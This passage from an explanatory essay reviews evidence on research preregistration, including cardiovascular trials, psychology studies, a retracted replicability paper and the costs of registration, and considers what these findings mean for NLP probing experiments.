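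Søgaard and colleagues' argument about p-hacking is more psychological. Someone who has publicly predicted a positive result may feel obliged to defend it, and if the first result is negative, adjusting the analysis takes less work than the honest course of amending the registration and running more experiments. This could lead to p-hacking, but researchers are also attached to hypotheses they haven't registered, and registering the analysis at least makes the adjustment visible.

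Researchers often can't specify a model before they have worked with the data, so Hofman and colleagues divide their form into two parts. Researchers complete the first part before any training, describing the question, outcome, input features, data, metrics and baselines. They complete the second when the model is final but untested, recording its settings, any earlier use of the test data and any changes to their original answers.

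The researchers tried the preregistration form on six PhD students in machine learning, who each had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. The data included 12 possible outcome measures and 24 possible predictors. The researchers had to remind several students to commit to specific choices. They think some students would probably have tried both classification and regression without the form and kept whichever did better. One student had registered a plan to fill in missing values with the mean and later preferred the mode, but kept to the mean because of the plan.

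At the end, the researchers asked the students what they would do if test accuracy was lower than expected. Three said they would follow the plan. The other three described changing the model and going back to the test data, although they had just spent a session on a procedure meant to prevent this.

The trial had no control group, and the researchers were there to give reminders, so it can't show that the form changes behaviour by itself. It also provides no evidence about baselines. Hofman and colleagues left that question out because they didn't expect the students to know earlier work on the problem.

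### Results from medicine and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviews 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the same US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was preregistered, and 17 of them (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 on were preregistered, and only two (8 percent) did.

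Twelve of the 25 registered trials reported a significant positive effect on some other cardiovascular measure. If the investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, 12 to 14 of the 25 could have claimed success, about the same share as before 2000. Seven of the 30 earlier papers didn't specify a main outcome.

However, registration began at the same time as other changes. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so tougher comparison treatments probably don't explain the drop. But ordinary care had improved, so new treatments could add less, and the institute had become directly involved in nearly 80 percent of the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design can't show that registration caused the drop.

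*Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* reports that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely as unregistered ones to favour the new drug, even after the analysis adjusted for sample size, blinding and industry sponsorship. One possible explanation given in the paper is that researchers registered trials early when they expected them to go well.

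In psychology, findings about preregistration depend on the kind of registration studied. Scheel and colleagues, Toth and colleagues, and Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, all found fewer positive results in registered work, but their samples included registered reports. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, excluded registered reports and paired each of 193 preregistered studies that had earned a prize or badge with an unregistered study from the same year that cited similar literature.

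| Comparison | Kind of registration | Positive results, registered (%) | Positive results, unregistered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | 44 | 96 |
| Toth and colleagues | Both kinds | 48 | 66 |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | 64 | 79 |
| Van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary preregistration | 69 | 68 |

The gap is largest for registered reports and absent for ordinary preregistration, which suggests that peer review of the plan and the promise to publish account for much of the effect. But van den Akker and colleagues counted only tests of registered hypotheses in the preregistered studies, while in the others they counted nearly every result in the results section. That broader count includes minor results that nobody had much reason to make significant, which may have hidden a difference.

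The evidence on effect sizes is also mixed. In Schäfer and Schwarz's sample, the median correlation was 0.16 in preregistered studies and 0.36 in the others. Van den Akker and colleagues found means of 0.29 and 0.36, and the difference wasn't significant. Schäfer and Schwarz didn't match studies by topic, so differences in topic may explain some of their larger gap.

Preregistration is more clearly associated with planning. Van den Akker and colleagues found that 55 percent of preregistered studies included a power analysis, compared with 23 percent of the others, and that the median sample size was 216, compared with 116. Researchers who preregister may be more careful, so these differences don't show what would happen if everyone had to preregister.

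These percentages don't measure how often authors depart from their plans. Van den Akker and colleagues departed from their own plan in a way that readers can assess. They planned for 210 preregistered studies but ended up with 193, and they changed which hypotheses counted in the main comparison. They reported that comparison both ways, with p-values of 0.96 and 0.98, so the change made no difference to the conclusion.

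*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 standard papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity. The standard papers didn't score higher on any of the 19 criteria. Peer reviewers had already helped to improve the registered reports' designs, so we can't tell from the ratings what recording a plan achieves without review.

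### Does anyone compare the plan with the paper?

Preregistering a study can restrain a researcher even if nobody reads the registration, but someone has to read it to find departures from the plan. This checking failed for a paper about good research practice. Researchers at four universities spent six years discovering and replicating 16 new findings in social and behavioural science. UC Santa Barbara presented the work as showing that preregistration, large samples and faithful replication can achieve high replicability.

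*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024, after a critique by Bak-Coleman and Devezer and an investigation of more than seven months. According to the retraction notice, which Jessica Hullman (2024) quotes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, the measures and analyses behind the paper's main claim were not preregistered, although the paper had stated that they were, and outcome measures were selected with knowledge of the data. One of the paper's authors was the executive director of the Center for Open Science, a leading advocate of preregistration.

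The public files did reveal the mismatch. Hullman, who reviewed the paper for the investigation, searched them for the pilot studies' preregistrations and found only a handful. But that search took place after publication, and two earlier reviewers had already complained that the paper included too little about the pilots. In a comment on Hullman's post, Andrew Gelman notes that many published papers have similar problems and that retractions are too rare and take too much work to be a general remedy.

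We have little evidence about how often reviewers check papers against their plans in ordinary cases. Van den Akker and colleagues found that journals took 258 days on average to accept preregistered papers and 269 days to accept the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Checking a paper against its plan should take extra time, so the lack of a clear delay may mean that few reviewers do it, or that better-documented papers save time elsewhere.

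Hullman, a co-author of the predictive-modelling study, calls preregistration "an honor system" in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*. Some students in that study pointed out that researchers could deviate from a plan without anyone noticing, or use training and test data other than those they had described. One suggested logging every step of data preparation and training. The hashes in recent probing protocols cover part of this, but someone still has to compare them with the files.

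### Is it worth the cost?

Van Miltenburg and colleagues say that in their experience preregistration adds little work, since ethics boards often require a similar description. Søgaard and colleagues expect preregistration forms to grow as people add requirements, but they are more concerned about how preregistration would affect the choice of research topics.

They give the example of a study by Pires and colleagues of how a multilingual version of BERT transfers knowledge between languages. Transfer worked best between languages with similar structures, but the researchers could hardly have listed in advance every dimension that might matter. Exploratory work like this needs no registration. But if registration becomes a mark of prestige, supervisors may steer students away from exploration. In psychology, van den Akker and colleagues found that preregistered papers received 18.3 citations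 on average and the others 15.1. This hints that preregistration is rewarded, though the kind of researcher who preregisters may explain the difference.

Registered reports are meant to reduce publication bias, but Søgaard and colleagues suggest two ways in which bias could persist or get worse:

- Researchers may register only hypotheses that are almost certain to succeed.
- Negative results may be rare because they are hard to establish. One good implementation shows that a technique can help, whereas showing that it never helps would require trying every implementation.

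The second point is weaker for a probing study that fixes its comparison in advance, because the negative claim is narrow. Researchers don't need to try every possible probe to show that a particular probe did not beat a particular baseline by one point.

If one researcher publicly registers an idea before doing any work, another may abandon it, and the field loses what might have been two independent studies. This flag-planting is easier to avoid, because researchers can keep registered plans private for up to four years on the Open Science Framework and indefinitely on AsPredicted. Søgaard and colleagues acknowledge this solution, but note that private plans can't stop two groups from doing the same study.

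Finally, they worry that stricter standards, while reducing false positives, also cause researchers to miss real effects. An error in most NLP research wastes little beyond computing and working time, so they would require reviewed registration only for confirmatory research in areas where society can tolerate little risk, such as medical or legal decision support. That standard would probably require registration for a probe meant to warn of deception in a deployed model, but not for a study of where a model encodes tense.

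This is a sensible limit on a mandatory, peer-reviewed scheme, but a less persuasive reason not to file a private plan voluntarily. A private plan needs no reviewers and doesn't reserve a research topic for whoever files it.

### What carries over to probing

Registration is more credible in medicine partly because a large trial takes years and many people know about it. A researcher can run a probing experiment privately and register it afterwards, but nobody can do that with a large trial. Søgaard and colleagues argue that NLP needs preregistration less partly because experiments are fast, so others can correct mistakes quickly. But the same speed makes a registration date weaker evidence that the plan came before the results in a probing study than in a clinical trial.

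Public test data have a similar effect. Anyone can download a dataset and an open model and compute the activations, so there is no clear date before which nobody could have had the results. Researchers can set such a date by registering the plan and the trained predictors before collecting the test items. If the researchers studying complaints test only on messages that customers write after the registration date, they can't have seen the probe's score on those messages when they made the plan.

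The heart trials also show why a probing plan needs a decision rule. Researchers can choose among layers, metrics and baselines after seeing the results, just as trial researchers could choose among secondary outcomes.

### Other ways to limit the same choices

Researchers can report every reasonable analysis instead of choosing one in advance, which is often practical for probes. In the earlier example with 12 layers and five equally accurate baselines, the 60 gaps would average about zero, and a table of them all would show readers that the five-point gap was one of the largest. Noël's 36 prompt pairs served the same purpose. However, researchers can still decide which analyses are reasonable after seeing the results. Registering the list of analyses beforehand would remove most of this freedom.

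Another option is to let someone else hold the test labels. Hofman and colleagues describe competitions in which an organiser publishes the training data, keeps the test labels secret and scores the predictions that teams submit. This doesn't rely on teams' honesty about whether they opened the test set. Teams that can submit many times can still use their scores to fit the test set, so the organiser has to limit submissions. For probing, the organiser should also supply well-tuned text baselines, because a team could otherwise compare its probe with a weak baseline.

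Independent replication can find errors that a plan wouldn't prevent. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* re-examines four papers that compared more complex models with a simple baseline, logistic regression, for predicting civil war. The main findings of all four were invalid because information had leaked between training and test data. In one case, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. They could have preregistered that step, followed the plan exactly, and still had the leak. A plan wouldn't have prevented the coding error that Johny and Sankoorikal found in the EEG study either.

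However, replication comes late, and only for papers that somebody chooses to check. Replicators also make choices of their own, so for the replications of 274 claims in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, reviewers assessed the studies before the researchers ran them.
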